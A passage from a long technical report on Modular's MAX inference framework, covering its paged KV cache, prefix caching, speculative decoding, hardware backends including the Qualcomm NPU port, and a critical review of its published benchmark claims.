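where the first 2 stands for the key and the value, and the last for the two bytes in each number. A text of 8,192 tokens therefore needs exactly 1 GiB. An H100 with 80 GB of memory has room for about 60 such texts beside the weights, and somewhat fewer in practice because the runtime needs working memory too. The KV cache, more than the model itself, thus limits how many long conversations a GPU can handle at once.

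The server cannot predict how long an answer will be. If it reserved one contiguous block of memory for the maximum of 8,192 tokens, a request that ended after 1,000 would waste most of its gigabyte. A paged cache instead consists of small blocks, called pages, that the server assigns as the text grows. With pages of 256 tokens, the default size for Gemma 3, the same request uses four pages, or 128 MiB, and wastes only the last 24 token slots.

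Modular's *PagedKVCacheManager* documents the part of MAX that manages the paged KV cache. The manager creates a fixed number of pages at startup, assigns pages to each request, updates its records after each pass, and reclaims the pages when the request ends. Attention kernels use a lookup table to find each request's pages. The table can stay at one address while its contents change, which also suits device graphs.

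Pages also let requests that begin with the same text share data, which is called prefix caching. If 50 requests begin with the same 2,048-token instructions, separate copies would take up 12.5 GiB, but one shared copy takes up only 256 MiB, and the model has to process the instructions only once. *Paged Attention & Prefix Caching Now Available in MAX Serve* (Kermani, 2025) announced prefix caching together with the paged cache, and Modular's *Prefix caching* states that it is now on by default. The shared text must start at the beginning of the prompt, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it.

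MAX identifies reusable pages by a hash, a short number computed from their contents. The default is a fast 64-bit hash. Two different texts could in principle have the same hash, and a request might then receive the wrong data. Since release 26.5, operators can choose SHA-256, which makes such a match practically impossible, even if an attacker tries to cause one. Sharing pages also creates a privacy risk, because a cached prefix shortens the wait for the first token. Someone who guesses the start of another user's prompt might confirm the guess by measuring that wait. To prevent this, a request can include a "salt", a value that restricts sharing to requests with the same salt. Both protections are optional, and a company that serves several customers from one server has good reason to use them.

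When GPU memory runs short, MAX can move pages to the CPU's memory or to disk. It can also store keys and values as 8-bit numbers, which roughly halves the cache's size. Modular describes the accuracy as close to that of the 16-bit version.

### Speculative decoding

A normal pass reads all the weights to produce one token per request. With speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The server keeps the proposals up to the first rejection and adds one token from the large model. For Gemma 4 12B, MAX supports a draft model that proposes seven tokens at a time. If each proposed token had an independent 80% chance of acceptance, each pass of the large model would yield about 4.2 tokens on average.

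The method preserves the distribution of answers only if the server handles rejections correctly. Suppose the draft model proposes its most likely token, "cat", and the large model gives "cat" a probability of 30%. The server should accept "cat" 30% of the time and otherwise choose among the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If it chose among all tokens after a rejection, it could still pick "cat", which would then appear 51% of the time. Modular changed its Gemma 4 code in release 26.5 to draw from the correct distribution.

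Speculative decoding takes extra memory, since the draft model has its own weights and usually its own KV cache. It also wastes computation on rejected tokens, so it helps most when the GPU has spare arithmetic capacity.

### Which parts were already open

Most of the decisions in this process happen in code that was already open source. According to Modular, that code includes the Mojo programming interfaces. Before October, outsiders could therefore read how to request a device graph, for example, but not how the runtime creates one.

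| Function | Already open source (Apache 2.0) | Newly source available (MAX License) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | KV cache pages, interfaces for buffers | Device memory allocators |
| Queues | Interfaces for queues and events | Their implementation |
| Device graphs | Interfaces, choice of models that use them | Recording and replay |
| Several devices | Rules for dividing tensors, communication kernels | Launching and coordinating the work |
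| Batching, prefix caching, speculative decoding | Scheduling and model code | The runtime functions they call |

Hauptmann and Kosmyna (2026) state in *paged kv.rs* that they borrowed the design of their paged cache and continuous batching from MAX's open-source schedulers. They wrote their own code in Rust and published it under the GNU General Public License. Developers can study the newly published runtime in the same way, but the MAX License would not let them copy its source into a separate public project.

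The closed runtime already offered some help with debugging. When an operation fails on a GPU, the error can include the line of Python that defined the operation. Modular added this because the failure may appear long after the CPU queued the work. Errors inside the runtime were harder to find. Before release 26.5, the setting that was supposed to turn on the new memory allocator for NVIDIA GPUs had no effect and produced no warning, so an operator who still ran out of memory had little chance of discovering why. With the source, a developer can trace a setting to the code that should use it.

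Before this release, security reviewers could inspect how the server separates users' requests but not how the runtime reuses the memory for those requests, and some errors involve both. In one bug that Modular fixed in release 26.5, a leftover copy operation could overwrite a KV cache page after the server had assigned it to new data. To rule out such errors, a reviewer has to follow a page from the scheduler through the queues to the allocator. The loader also needs review because a compiled model contains machine code, so opening one from an untrusted source is as risky as running an unfamiliar program. Reading the source doesn't guarantee that the packages Modular distributes match it, so reviewers can rely on what they read only if they can build the same version and use that build instead.

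An engineer who brings MAX to a new chip can now see that the runtime requires a device to provide memory, queues, events, copies and a way to launch kernels. Device graphs are optional, as the Apple support shows. Much of the serving layer should work without changes, but some features have depended on one maker's hardware. For example, until release 26.5, MAX could transfer KV caches between separate prompt-processing and token-generating servers only on NVIDIA GPUs. In that release, one of the components that move the cache to CPU memory or disk still required CUDA.

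## How the hardware backends carry one program to different chips

To run models on a new chip, MAX needs a hardware backend and a set of kernels written to suit the chip's memory and arithmetic units. The backend consists of a compilation target, which lets the compiler produce the chip's instructions, and a device interface, which gives the runtime access to memory, queues and kernel launches.

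The compilation target lets the Mojo compiler produce machine code for the chip. The compiler uses LLVM for the last steps, so a chip that LLVM already supports needs much less work. Engineers mainly have to give Mojo programmers access to the chip's special instructions, such as those for multiplying small blocks of numbers. A startup whose chip has no LLVM support has to write that support first.

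The device interface connects MAX to the chipmaker's driver. Its central part is `DeviceContext`, which Mojo's *device_context* describes as a single stream of execution on an accelerator. Programs use it to allocate memory, copy data, and compile and launch kernels. Developers who add a chip implement these calls for its driver, and programs that use them can mostly stay the same.

How much kernel work a chip needs depends on the operation. For an elementwise operation such as addition, engineers only have to change how the kernel divides the numbers among the chip's cores. Matrix multiplication and attention depend so heavily on the chip's memory and matrix units that engineers usually rewrite their kernels for each kind of chip. Above the kernels, all chips share the serving layer, most of the graph compiler and, with some exceptions, the model code.

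For the chips whose support Modular has published, the Mojo compiler and kernels are open source, but the code that implements the device interface is source-available under the MAX License.

In the forum thread *How exactly does Modular / Mojo extend beyond CPU and GPU*, a developer doubts that this arrangement scales. The developer points out that the attention code checks very early whether the chip is an NVIDIA GPU, then continues in separate functions with different names. Support for an Intel GPU might add another such branch, whereas LLVM has a standard way to register a new target. The objection is fair for attention, because the graph uses the same operation for every chip but the programs that implement it have little in common. Matrix multiplication kernels share more across chips.

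### Tile sizes and compile-time specialization

A matrix multiplication kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and computes one tile at a time, which lets it reuse numbers it has already loaded. In the earlier example with two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, each number in the output depends on a full row of the left matrix and a full column of the right one, or 8,192 numbers. If the kernel fetched these separately for every output number, it would read about 275 GB in a 16-bit format. With tiles of 128 rows and 256 columns, the output has 512 tiles, and each tile needs only 128 rows and 256 columns of input:

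512 × (128 + 256) × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.6 GB

Larger tiles would reduce this further, but the kernel has to keep its working data in a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. Whole rows and columns do not fit there, so the kernel loads them in slices. If each slice is 64 numbers deep, one pair of slices takes up

(128 + 256) × 64 × 2 bytes = 48 KiB

The kernel needs room for at least two pairs so that it can multiply one while the next loads, and more pairs help cover delays. Each core of NVIDIA's B200 GPU has 228 KB of this memory, enough for four pairs. AMD's MI355X has 160 KB per core, enough for three.

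Mojo programmers can write such choices as compile-time parameters. *Structured Mojo Kernels Part 4* (Riccardi, 2026), a post on Modular's blog, gives the examples `comptime BM = 128` and `comptime BN = 256` for the height and width of a tile. One tiling loop in the source can then produce a version with four pairs for the B200 and another with three for the MI355X. Because the compiler has these values before the program runs, it can reserve exactly the right amount of memory and arrange the loop in advance, and the kernel spends no time looking up the values. The conditions mentioned earlier, which select code for a particular chip, work the same way.

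### What NVIDIA and AMD kernels have in common

NVIDIA and AMD GPUs load data and coordinate threads differently, so a fast NVIDIA kernel needs more than a good tile size to run fast on an AMD chip. Conventional kernels mix data loading and thread coordination with arithmetic across thousands of lines of code, where a misplaced synchronization step can corrupt the results without an error message. *Structured Mojo Kernels Part 1* (Riccardi, 2026) describes Modular's attempt to separate the three.

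A structured kernel has three kinds of components. TileIO moves tiles between the main memory and the fast memory. TileOp multiplies them. TilePipeline coordinates the two, so that TileOp does not start on a tile before it has arrived and TileIO does not overwrite a tile still in use. These are names for a pattern, and the kernel library contains specific versions of each. For the B200 and the MI355X, they have to do quite different things:

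| Component | NVIDIA B200 | AMD MI355X |
|---|---|---|
| TileIO | A copy engine moves tiles while the threads do other work | Threads load tiles together |
| TilePipeline | Hardware barriers track which data has arrived | Simpler barriers and shared counters |
| TileOp | Results accumulate in 256 KB of dedicated memory | Results accumulate in registers |

The kernels also divide work among threads differently. GPUs run threads in groups of 32 on NVIDIA chips and 64 on AMD chips. In Modular's B200 kernel, some groups load data and others multiply. Loading takes few registers, and the chip can give the spare ones to the groups that multiply. The MI355X always divides its registers equally among the groups, so if half of them only loaded data, a large part of the registers would go unused. Modular's AMD kernel therefore uses two sets of four groups. While one set multiplies a pair of slices,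 the other loads the next pair, and then they swap.

The kernels for the two chips still share the way they cut matrices into tiles, the types that describe a tile's layout in memory, and the use of compile-time parameters. Riccardi argues that the code that combines the components can also stay the same while engineers swap the components. In April 2026, Modular was still only planning this. It intended to write one kernel for the MI355X and NVIDIA's A100 and H100 that would be slow at first, then replace its general components with faster ones for each chip. The two existing kernels, one with fixed roles and one with alternating roles, were separate programs in separate folders. Modular's documentation likewise describes the *structured_kernels* package as shared components for SM100, NVIDIA's code name for the B200's generation.

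The measured reductions in code come from reuse on a single chip. When Modular rewrote its B200 matrix multiplication in this style, the code shrank from 14,683 lines to 7,634 and ran at the same speed. A convolution, an operation common in image models, then took only about 130 more lines because it could reuse everything except the tile loader. NVIDIA's CUTLASS library has a separate 870-line file for it. These numbers are good evidence that the components are well separated, which a portable kernel requires, but they do not measure how much code NVIDIA and AMD kernels can share while running at full speed.

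### Adding Qualcomm's accelerators

Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Ultra is a data-center card with four chips, each with 16 cores and 32 GB of memory. The chips are NPUs (neural processing units), designed for neural networks rather than graphics. Modular had never added an accelerator other than a GPU, so this port is a harder test of MAX's design than a port to another GPU would have been. *Modular and Qualcomm* (Reyes, Handa and colleagues, 2026) describes the port step by step. It appeared three weeks after Qualcomm completed its purchase of Modular, and no outside group has repeated the work.

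A GPU typically adds two long lists of numbers by starting a huge number of threads that handle a few numbers each. The Qualcomm chip has far fewer threads, so each one loops through a long stretch of the lists. The chip's vector unit speeds up the loop by applying one instruction to many numbers at once, and a separate matrix unit multiplies large matrices. Programmers have to copy data explicitly between main memory and the small memory on the chip, because the chip has no cache hierarchy to hide the delay of accessing main memory.

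LLVM already supported Hexagon, the processor design in Qualcomm's chip, so the team did not have to write a new code generator. It added ways for Mojo programmers to control the matrix unit and the copy engine. It then implemented `DeviceContext` on top of Qualcomm's driver interface, with two main adaptations. The chip takes work from one queue, whereas GPUs can have several, and a launch specifies cores and threads instead of a GPU's grid of thread blocks.

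Kernel arguments caused more trouble because a Mojo kernel receives separate arguments, each with its own type, while Qualcomm's interface expects one array of memory addresses. Mojo code can inspect a kernel's signature during compilation, so the team wrote the conversion in Mojo instead of adding a special compiler pass, as compiler engineers normally would. The first complete test sent one elementwise operation through the graph compiler to the chip.

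For elementwise operations, Modular separates the calculation from the loop that applies it. The line that adds two numbers can therefore stay the same on a GPU and an NPU, and only the loop changes.

The team chose GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, as the first complete model. The version they used has only 124 million parameters, but running it requires most parts of the stack. Kernel engineers wrote a matrix multiplication for the matrix unit, along with attention, normalization and the other operations. They connected these to the graph compiler one at a time until the compiler could build the whole model.

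Enabling the model took a few days. At first it ran about 1.6 times slower than a PyTorch version on the same hardware. After roughly three weeks of optimization, it ran 6.7 times as fast as the PyTorch version. These figures imply that the optimized version ran almost eleven times as fast as the team's first version on the same chip.

Much of that work was specific to this hardware. The matrix unit accepts data only in a special layout. When the model generates one token for one user, the input has a single row, and converting data to that layout takes more time than the matrix unit saves. The team wrote a separate kernel for this case that uses the vector unit. It also fused the operations of each layer into custom operations and reduced the time spent in the driver.

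Some engineers started on kernels for Google's Gemma 4 while others were still working on GPT-2. They could test each kernel without waiting for the rest of the model. The largest new piece was this chip's first attention kernel to read the paged KV cache.

Gemma 4 31B needs about 60 GB for its weights in a 16-bit format, nearly twice the memory of one chip, so the team split each layer across all four chips. As in the earlier two-GPU example, the chips must add up their partial results before the model can continue. MAX does this with Qualcomm's communication library, which uses the host computer's CPU to coordinate every exchange. This slows the model down, and Reyes and colleagues list the problem as unfinished work.

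The team found that the output matched a reference version within the allowed tolerance. It then started the model with MAX's normal serving command and did not have to change the server. Reyes and colleagues describe the speed as on par with existing software for the card, a much more modest result than the one for GPT-2. The team later added 6-bit weights and an 8-bit KV cache.

In the last three weeks of the port, the team added speculative decoding and a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, each of which took a couple of days to enable and tune. Speculative decoding suits this chip particularly well because the small draft model proposes three tokens, so the large model processes four rows at once instead of one, which makes the matrix unit worth using. The mixture-of-experts version needed two new kernels, one to choose the experts and one to run them. The team split every expert across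 all four chips because placing different experts on different chips would have required a lot of communication through the CPU.

Reyes and colleagues write that new hardware requires developers to rewrite "none" of their stack. This is close to true for someone who uses a finished port. The serving layer stayed the same, and the graph compiler did not need a separate copy. But the optimized GPT-2 was a variant with fused operations made for the Qualcomm chip, so the model code was not entirely shared. The port's developers also had to write the device interface and every demanding kernel.

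Support for the Cloud AI 100's successor, the Dragonfly AI 200, was at an early stage in August. The Mojo compiler worked on it and GPT-2 ran, but the team was still testing and optimizing the rest. The chip natively supports 8-bit floating point and bfloat16, two number formats that many current models use. Reyes and colleagues also planned to support longer texts and models beyond Gemma 4.

### How long a port takes, and when it becomes fast

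Reyes and colleagues write in one passage that the Gemma 4 work took under six months from the first Gemma kernel to a live endpoint, and in another that it took under a quarter from a working Mojo compiler. The second period should be longer, since nobody could run a Mojo kernel on the chip before the compiler worked. The two statements can both be true, because anything under three months is also under six, but six months is the safer figure for planning.

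In its ModCon announcement, Modular claims that adding Qualcomm's chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium took less than a tenth of the usual engineering effort. It does not say which earlier projects it used for comparison or how many people worked on each port. The Qualcomm port also benefited from existing LLVM support, from Qualcomm's engineers improving their driver interface when MAX exposed problems in it, and from the team's use of AI agents to optimize kernels and port models. An outside chipmaker could use AI agents too, but might lack the other two advantages.

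Google's TPU is a better test in this respect. Modular says a few engineers from the company HTEC added TPU support in a few months, with Modular only in a supporting role. MAX's compiler and runtime were still closed at the time, so HTEC presumably had private access to them. Without an account as detailed as the one for Qualcomm, it is hard to judge what the engineers had to write or how well their port performs.

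Modular made its platform generally available on AMD's MI300 and MI325 GPUs in June 2025 and advertised "industry-leading throughput" on the newer MI355X in September. Because Modular already supported AMD GPUs, most of the work for the MI355X was probably adapting and tuning kernels. The Qualcomm team had to create a device interface for a chip that works differently, so a short port to a new generation of GPUs is little help in estimating how long a new architecture will take.

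The same Mojo code can also perform very differently on two chips that both run it correctly. Veitner wrote a kernel that sums a long list of numbers and measured 985 GB per second on an H100 and 167 GB per second on a consumer GPU. The kernel used only 30% of the H100's memory bandwidth, compared with 50% of the consumer GPU's. Veitner then gave each thread more numbers to add, because a fast memory sits partly idle if the threads do not request enough data at once.

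Because Modular tunes its kernels in advance, someone also has to repeat the search for good settings on each new chip. The best number of slices, for example, depends on the chip's memory and on how quickly it loads and multiplies data. NAND Research's analysts write that broader hardware support will allow a single codebase for many makers' chips "in theory". The Qualcomm port suggests that most of the codebase can be the same, but that a company comparing chips with untuned kernels may reject one that would have been faster after a few weeks of work.

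### Which backends are public

The source that Modular published in October covers only part of the hardware that the company had listed as supported in August. For other chips, it plans to release "plugins" later, but it has named only two of them:

| Hardware | State of support by August 2026 | Backend source |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA and AMD GPUs | In production on Modular's cloud service | Published |
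| Apple silicon | GPU serving for most compatible models | Published |
| CPUs | Supported | Published |
| Qualcomm Dragonfly | AI 200 runs GPT-2 | Promised |
| Google TPU | Ported by HTEC, not yet in production | Promised |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | Serves Gemma 4 | Not named |
| AWS Trainium | Announced, not yet in production | Not named |

Some of the published backends are more mature than others. In its mid-2026 release notes, *MAX 26.4 / Mojo 1.0.0b2*, Modular announced that Apple GPUs from the M3 onward could now run Llama and Qwen models that fit in the computer's memory. NVIDIA and AMD GPUs were already handling production traffic.

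What "supported" means also varies widely among the newer accelerators. In August, Modular listed Dragonfly as supported when the AI 200 could run GPT-2 but not yet a large modern model. It also listed Trainium, without describing how the port worked or which models ran on it. The October promise mentions "other chips", which may well include Trainium, but Modular has not committed to publishing that backend. It has not committed to publishing one for the Cloud AI 100 Ultra either, unless the Dragonfly plugin turns out to cover it.

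None of these plugins seems to have appeared in the weeks after the release. Modular's notes for the test version of 26 October mention no plugin for Qualcomm chips, TPUs or Trainium. In November, the October announcement was still the latest post shown on Modular's website.

The announcement's phrase "complete MAX source code" is accurate only if "MAX" means the shared framework and the plugins count as separate products. It does not fit the platform Modular had presented two months earlier. In September, 안 reported that the platform supported chips from six major makers. The article does not name the makers, but they are probably NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, Google, Amazon and Qualcomm. Modular has published accelerator backends for only the first three.

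The missing backends matter most to the makers of new accelerators. All the accelerator backends in the release are for GPUs, so they show how MAX works with a device that launches grids of threads. A company with an NPU would learn more from the Qualcomm backend, which adapts the same interface to cores, a single queue and explicit copies. Until Modular publishes that backend, the company has only the written account of the port and the public interfaces, including an NPU device type listed in *max.driver*.

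A chipmaker that starts now also has to build on interfaces that are still changing. The October test version removed several functions and settings from `DeviceContext` and replaced an older type for describing tiles, so kernels that use that type no longer compile. Reyes and colleagues are working on a more general `DeviceContext` that should let hardware companies do more of the porting themselves. A company that can wait for it may avoid writing its device interface twice.

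## How fast MAX is and who has measured it

According to Modular's 2026 figures, MAX is faster than vLLM, SGLang and PyTorch, by margins of 15% to a factor of seven. Hardly anyone outside the company has tested the whole framework. Two small 2025 comparisons with vLLM reached opposite results, and the most careful independent study covers scientific programs written in Mojo, which do not use most of MAX.

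### What the numbers measure

Throughput is the number of tokens or requests a server handles per second across all users. Time to first token is how long a user waits before the answer begins, and latency per token is the average gap between later tokens. End-to-end latency covers the whole answer. Operators also watch P99 latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish, because an average can hide occasional long waits. Modular's *Benchmark MAX on NVIDIA or AMD GPUs* describes a command that measures throughput, time to first token and time per token. Modular adapted the command's script from vLLM's.

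Throughput needs a definition because it can include prompt tokens as well as generated ones. The cloud company Lambda ran Kimi K2.6 with vLLM on an NVIDIA HGX B200 server, with 32 requests at a time, prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 2,048. The server generated 1,408 tokens per second, but its throughput was 7,046 tokens per second with prompt tokens included.

Larger batches raise throughput but slow down each user's answer. According to *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200*, part of a public benchmark series by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, a B200 running vLLM handles 3,449 tokens per second if each user must receive 50 per second, but only 485 if each must receive 150. Testing one engine at the first setting and another at the second could therefore show a sevenfold difference between two equally good engines.

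The number format matters because a chip has to read the weights for every new token. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights halves the data it reads, which can make a model almost twice as fast for small batches. Some chips also don't support certain formats. In SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, the same version of vLLM delivered up to 2.95 times as much performance per dollar on a B200 as on an H200, partly because only the B200 has hardware for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic.

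Server settings can matter just as much. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* roughly tripled throughput on the same model, engine and 24 GPUs by adding features such as speculative decoding and better request routing. A speed difference between two engines run with default settings may therefore come mainly from those settings.

### Modular's results

| Model or customer | Chip | Baseline | Modular's result | Missing settings |
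|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | B200 | vLLM 0.18.2 (pre-release) | 15% higher throughput | Model variant, batch size, text lengths, number format |
| FLUX.2, March 2026 | B200 | PyTorch Diffusers with torch.compile | 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast | Denoising steps, caching |
| FLUX.2, later table | B200 | torch.compile | 5.5 to 7.3 times as fast | Caching |
| FLUX.2, later table | MI355X | torch.compile | 2.8 to 3.4 times as fast | Baseline times, caching |
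| Hippocratic AI | B300 | SGLang | About 22% faster on average | SGLang version, number of GPUs and users, number format |
| Inworld | Blackwell GPU | "Vanilla" vLLM | About 70% faster | vLLM version, batch size |

The Gemma figure comes from Modular's *Day Zero Launch* (2026), published on the day Google released the model. It does not specify whether the 15% applies to the 31-billion-parameter version or to the mixture-of-experts version, which uses only 4 billion parameters per token. Dakkak's slides from May show the larger version. Modular also checked that the answers remained accurate. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, MAX scored 95.94% and vLLM 94.69%. On ChartQA, which has questions about charts, MAX scored 84.69% and vLLM 84.38%. For AMD's MI355X, the announcement gives accuracy scores but no speed.

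The same slides compare MAX with vLLM on Kimi K2.5, again on a B200. In its notes for release 26.3, Modular makes the narrower claim that its 4-bit matrix multiplication for this model's experts is faster than the one in FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels, at every size it tested. That result covers only one kernel, so the effect on the whole model would be smaller. If a kernel takes 30% of a pass's time and that time falls by 20%, the whole pass becomes only 6% shorter. To test the full stack, an outsider could start from SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, in which vLLM's best setup on a single B200 server peaked at 4,021 tokens per second per GPU, with 4-bit weights, prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

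Modular's largest speedups are for FLUX.2, a model that creates an image by removing noise in many steps. The baseline is Diffusers, a PyTorch library for such models. In March, Modular (2026) reported that MAX was 4.1 times as fast for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Modular's *FLUX.2 Inference*, a later product page, gives a ratio of 7.0. But MAX's time rose from about 1.0 second to 1.87, while the baseline's rose from about 4.0 seconds to 13.07. The test must have changed, so the higher ratio is not evidence that MAX became faster.

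The product page attributes the speed to "compilation, not approximation". A rough calculation makes this doubtful. The page lists a 16-bit format and 32 billion parameters, and its sample images used 50 steps. The model divides an image of this size into 4,096 patches, and each step takes about two operations per parameter and patch:

50 × 2 × 32 billion × 4,096 ≈ 13 quadrillion operations

A B200 can perform at most about 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, so 50 full steps should take five to six seconds even at peak speed. The baseline's 13 seconds is consistent with this estimate, but MAX's 1.87 seconds is too short, so MAX probably skipped some of the work. It has several caching options for FLUX that reuse results from earlier steps, and Modular lets users trade some image quality for speed. If only MAX used such caching, its measured advantage reflects both the compiler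 and the reduced arithmetic.

Other companies have also made FLUX.2 much faster than plain Diffusers. NVIDIA combines caching with torch.compile and recorded GPU launches. Baseten reports 0.98 seconds on a B200 with 4-bit numbers, 2.3 times as fast as its own baseline, so that baseline must have taken about 2.3 seconds. Pruna AI reports 10 to 11 seconds for the unoptimized model on the same chip. Because baselines differ this much, a speedup means little without the measured times and settings.

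The AMD results for FLUX.2 have changed too. In March, Modular described the MI355X as only 4% slower than the B200, but in the later table it takes 3.93 seconds, 2.1 times as long as the B200. On the product page, Modular still calls AMD the cheapest option, at $0.009 per image against $0.011, and lists AMD's hardware prices as 25–40% lower. At those prices, an image that takes 2.1 times as long should cost 26–58% more to generate. Modular may have calculated the costs for generating several images at once, but it does not say so there.

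Hippocratic AI needs very short delays because its software holds spoken conversations with patients. In an evaluation of models with more than 400 billion parameters, Modular (2026) measured a mean time to first token under 500 milliseconds, a P99 latency about 30% better than Hippocratic AI's existing SGLang setup, and a mean latency about 22% better "for a specific workload". The 22% figure therefore applies only to that workload, and "22% faster" is ambiguous. An answer that previously took one second would take 780 milliseconds if MAX cut the time by 22%, or 820 milliseconds if it raised the speed by 22%.

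Modular's customer page identifies the model as Llama 3.1 405B and gives a limit of 800 milliseconds per conversational turn. Dakkak's slides state that the customer "switched to MAX", but the announcement from the same day describes production systems running on several frameworks, including SGLang and vLLM. Latency also depends on more than the framework. *Hippocratic AI*, published by DigitalOcean, attributes a 40% cut in P99 latency to DigitalOcean's infrastructure and the customer's model changes.

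Engineers from Modular and Inworld, which sells synthetic speech, spent almost eight weeks on a new speech system for Inworld and compared it with a "vanilla" vLLM version. The result is useful to a customer who can get the same help from Modular, but it does not separate the framework's contribution from the engineers'.

### Outside tests of the whole stack

*Modular MAX vs vLLM Performance Comparison on Vast.ai* (2025), published by a marketplace for rented GPUs, reports better results for MAX. The testers sent five prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, one after another, first on MAX and then on vLLM. MAX generated 90 tokens per second and vLLM 76. The average time to first token was 111 milliseconds for MAX and 215 for vLLM, but this difference came almost entirely from vLLM's first request, which took 698 milliseconds. The medians were 86 and 85 milliseconds. The script also counted words instead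 of tokens, and five requests without batching are little evidence of how either system would perform on a busy server.

A user in the forum thread *Inference performance issue* got the opposite result with the same model. The user ran MAX 25.6 and vLLM 0.10.1.1 on an H100, with ten requests at a time and 200 tokens in each prompt and each answer. MAX generated 800 tokens per second and vLLM 1,324. MAX also took about twice as long to produce the first token. Modular reproduced the gap and confirmed that MAX was using 16-bit numbers, not 32-bit ones as the user had suspected. Prefix caching narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Modular said that its own tests use more realistic data, such as real conversations and summaries of papers.

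The forum test is the stronger of the two because it used 500 requests and a published command, and Modular got the same result. But it covers only one small model with short texts, and both engines have changed a great deal since.

Larger benchmarks have mostly left MAX out. *Bench360* (2025) compares vLLM, SGLang, LMDeploy and TGI, and *AgentPerfBench* (2026) covers vLLM and SGLang. SemiAnalysis runs continuous tests on hundreds of chips, using SGLang, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM (Patel, Quilici and Shan, *InferenceX v2*, 2026). The best engine depends on the chip and the model. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* listed TensorRT-LLM as the best engine for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the B200 and SGLang as the best on the MI355X. Modular reports that MAX beats vLLM when running Gemma on a B200, but another engine could be faster there.

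vLLM has also improved since Modular's April test. By 19 May, SemiAnalysis was already using version 0.21.0. The vLLM project reports that new kernel fusions and other changes raised its throughput on Qwen 3.5 397B from 6.69 to 7.33 requests per second, with 256 requests at a time. If Gemma 4 gained as much, MAX's lead would shrink from 15% to about 5%, assuming that MAX stayed the same. These fusions also contradict Modular's claim that engines like vLLM cannot fuse kernels across operations.

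### Where Mojo kernels match CUDA and HIP

*Mojo* (Godoy, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested the Mojo language rather than MAX. The team, mostly from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, wrote four scientific programs in Mojo and compared them with CUDA versions on an NVIDIA H100 and with versions in HIP, AMD's programming interface, on an AMD MI300A. They ran the programs at least 100 times and did not tune the Mojo code for either chip.

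| Program | Mainly limited by | Mojo's speed relative to CUDA (H100) | Mojo's speed relative to HIP (MI300A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-point stencil (diffusion) | Memory | 82–87% | 100% |
| BabelStream, four simple array operations | Memory | 101–102% | 100% |
| BabelStream, dot product | Memory | 78% | 100% |
| miniBUDE (drug docking) | Arithmetic | 59–82% | 38% |
| Hartree–Fock (quantum chemistry) | Arithmetic and shared updates | 2–252% | Under 1% |

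Mojo did best on programs that mostly move data. Its dot product was slower than CUDA's on the H100, but the CUDA version used a thread layout designed specifically for NVIDIA chips, while the Mojo version used a compromise between NVIDIA and AMD. Mojo's stencil was also slower, which the team attributes to its using 24 registers per thread where CUDA used 21.

miniBUDE benefits from "fast math", a compiler option that permits slightly less exact arithmetic. Mojo did not offer it at the time. Without the option, CUDA fell behind Mojo, but HIP stayed ahead, so the missing option explains only part of the gap on AMD.

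Hartree–Fock relies on atomic operations, which let many threads update the same number without losing updates. With 256 atoms on the H100, Mojo took 187 milliseconds and CUDA took 472. With 1,024 atoms and a more detailed calculation, Mojo took 147 seconds and CUDA took under three. On the AMD chip, Mojo took 25 seconds for the 256-atom case and HIP took 0.18 seconds. The team reports a respectable combined score of 0.92 for this program but warns that it is misleading because the good NVIDIA results cancel out the bad AMD ones.

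These programs do not use the graph compiler, the serving layer or the matrix multiplications that Modular has tuned for years, so the percentages can't predict how fast MAX runs a language model. They do test the Mojo compiler, which all MAX kernels depend on. MAX also uses atomic operations on AMD GPUs when it sends tokens to experts, and Modular fixed a fault in that code in release 26.3. It is unclear whether the fault was related to the slow Hartree–Fock results.

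*Mojo* (2026), a paper on financial software, ranks MAX first for language model inference. It takes its performance data from published benchmarks, including Modular's own, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Tracing a result to its cause

The user who found MAX slower than vLLM recorded a detailed profile and took it to a conference, where NVIDIA experts saw no significant problem at first glance. With ten requests at a time, MAX needed about 12.5 milliseconds per token for each user and vLLM about 7.6. An H100 needs 4.8 milliseconds just to read the weights, so MAX either spent well over half its time on something else or read the weights inefficiently.

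The extra five milliseconds could come from slow kernels, operations that the graph compiler failed to fuse, or a CPU that launched kernels too slowly. Now that the compiler and runtime are source available, a developer can change the suspected rule or function, rebuild MAX and run the test again. If the gap disappears, the developer has found the cause, which a profile alone rarely proves.

*SPEED-Bench* (2026) gives such an explanation for two other engines. TensorRT-LLM had higher throughput than vLLM with speculative decoding, which the paper attributes largely to how each runtime handles the draft model. TensorRT-LLM attaches the draft model to the large model and records both in a single CUDA graph, while vLLM runs it as a separate engine, which creates more work for the CPU.

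Some of the Oak Ridge questions concern code that is fully open source. Godoy and colleagues wrote that the differences between Mojo and CUDA "need to be understood at lower compiler levels", and since August anyone has been able to study how the Mojo compiler assigns registers or handles atomic operations. Anyone can also use the user's published command to repeat the vLLM comparison on release 26.7 and, if MAX is still slower, trace the extra time through the compiler or the runtime.

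## What the MAX License allows and forbids

Modular's *MAX License*, dated 21 October 2026, lets a company run MAX on any number of devices. It limits how people may share the source and forbids anyone to use AI to turn the source into a substitute for MAX. Companies that sell MAX to other companies as a hosted service must display a Modular trademark.

### Which parts the license covers

The MAX License defines "MAX" as Modular's software development kits, the packages that developers download, and exempts every component that comes with a different license. It therefore governs the graph compiler, the runtime and the hardware backends, but not the kernels, the model and serving code, or the Python and Mojo interfaces, which remain under Apache 2.0.

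Modular lists `driver` and `engine` among its open-source Python modules, but despite their names, these are only the interfaces a program uses to select a device or start a model. Much of the work behind them happens in the runtime, which is under the MAX License.

### What people may do with the code

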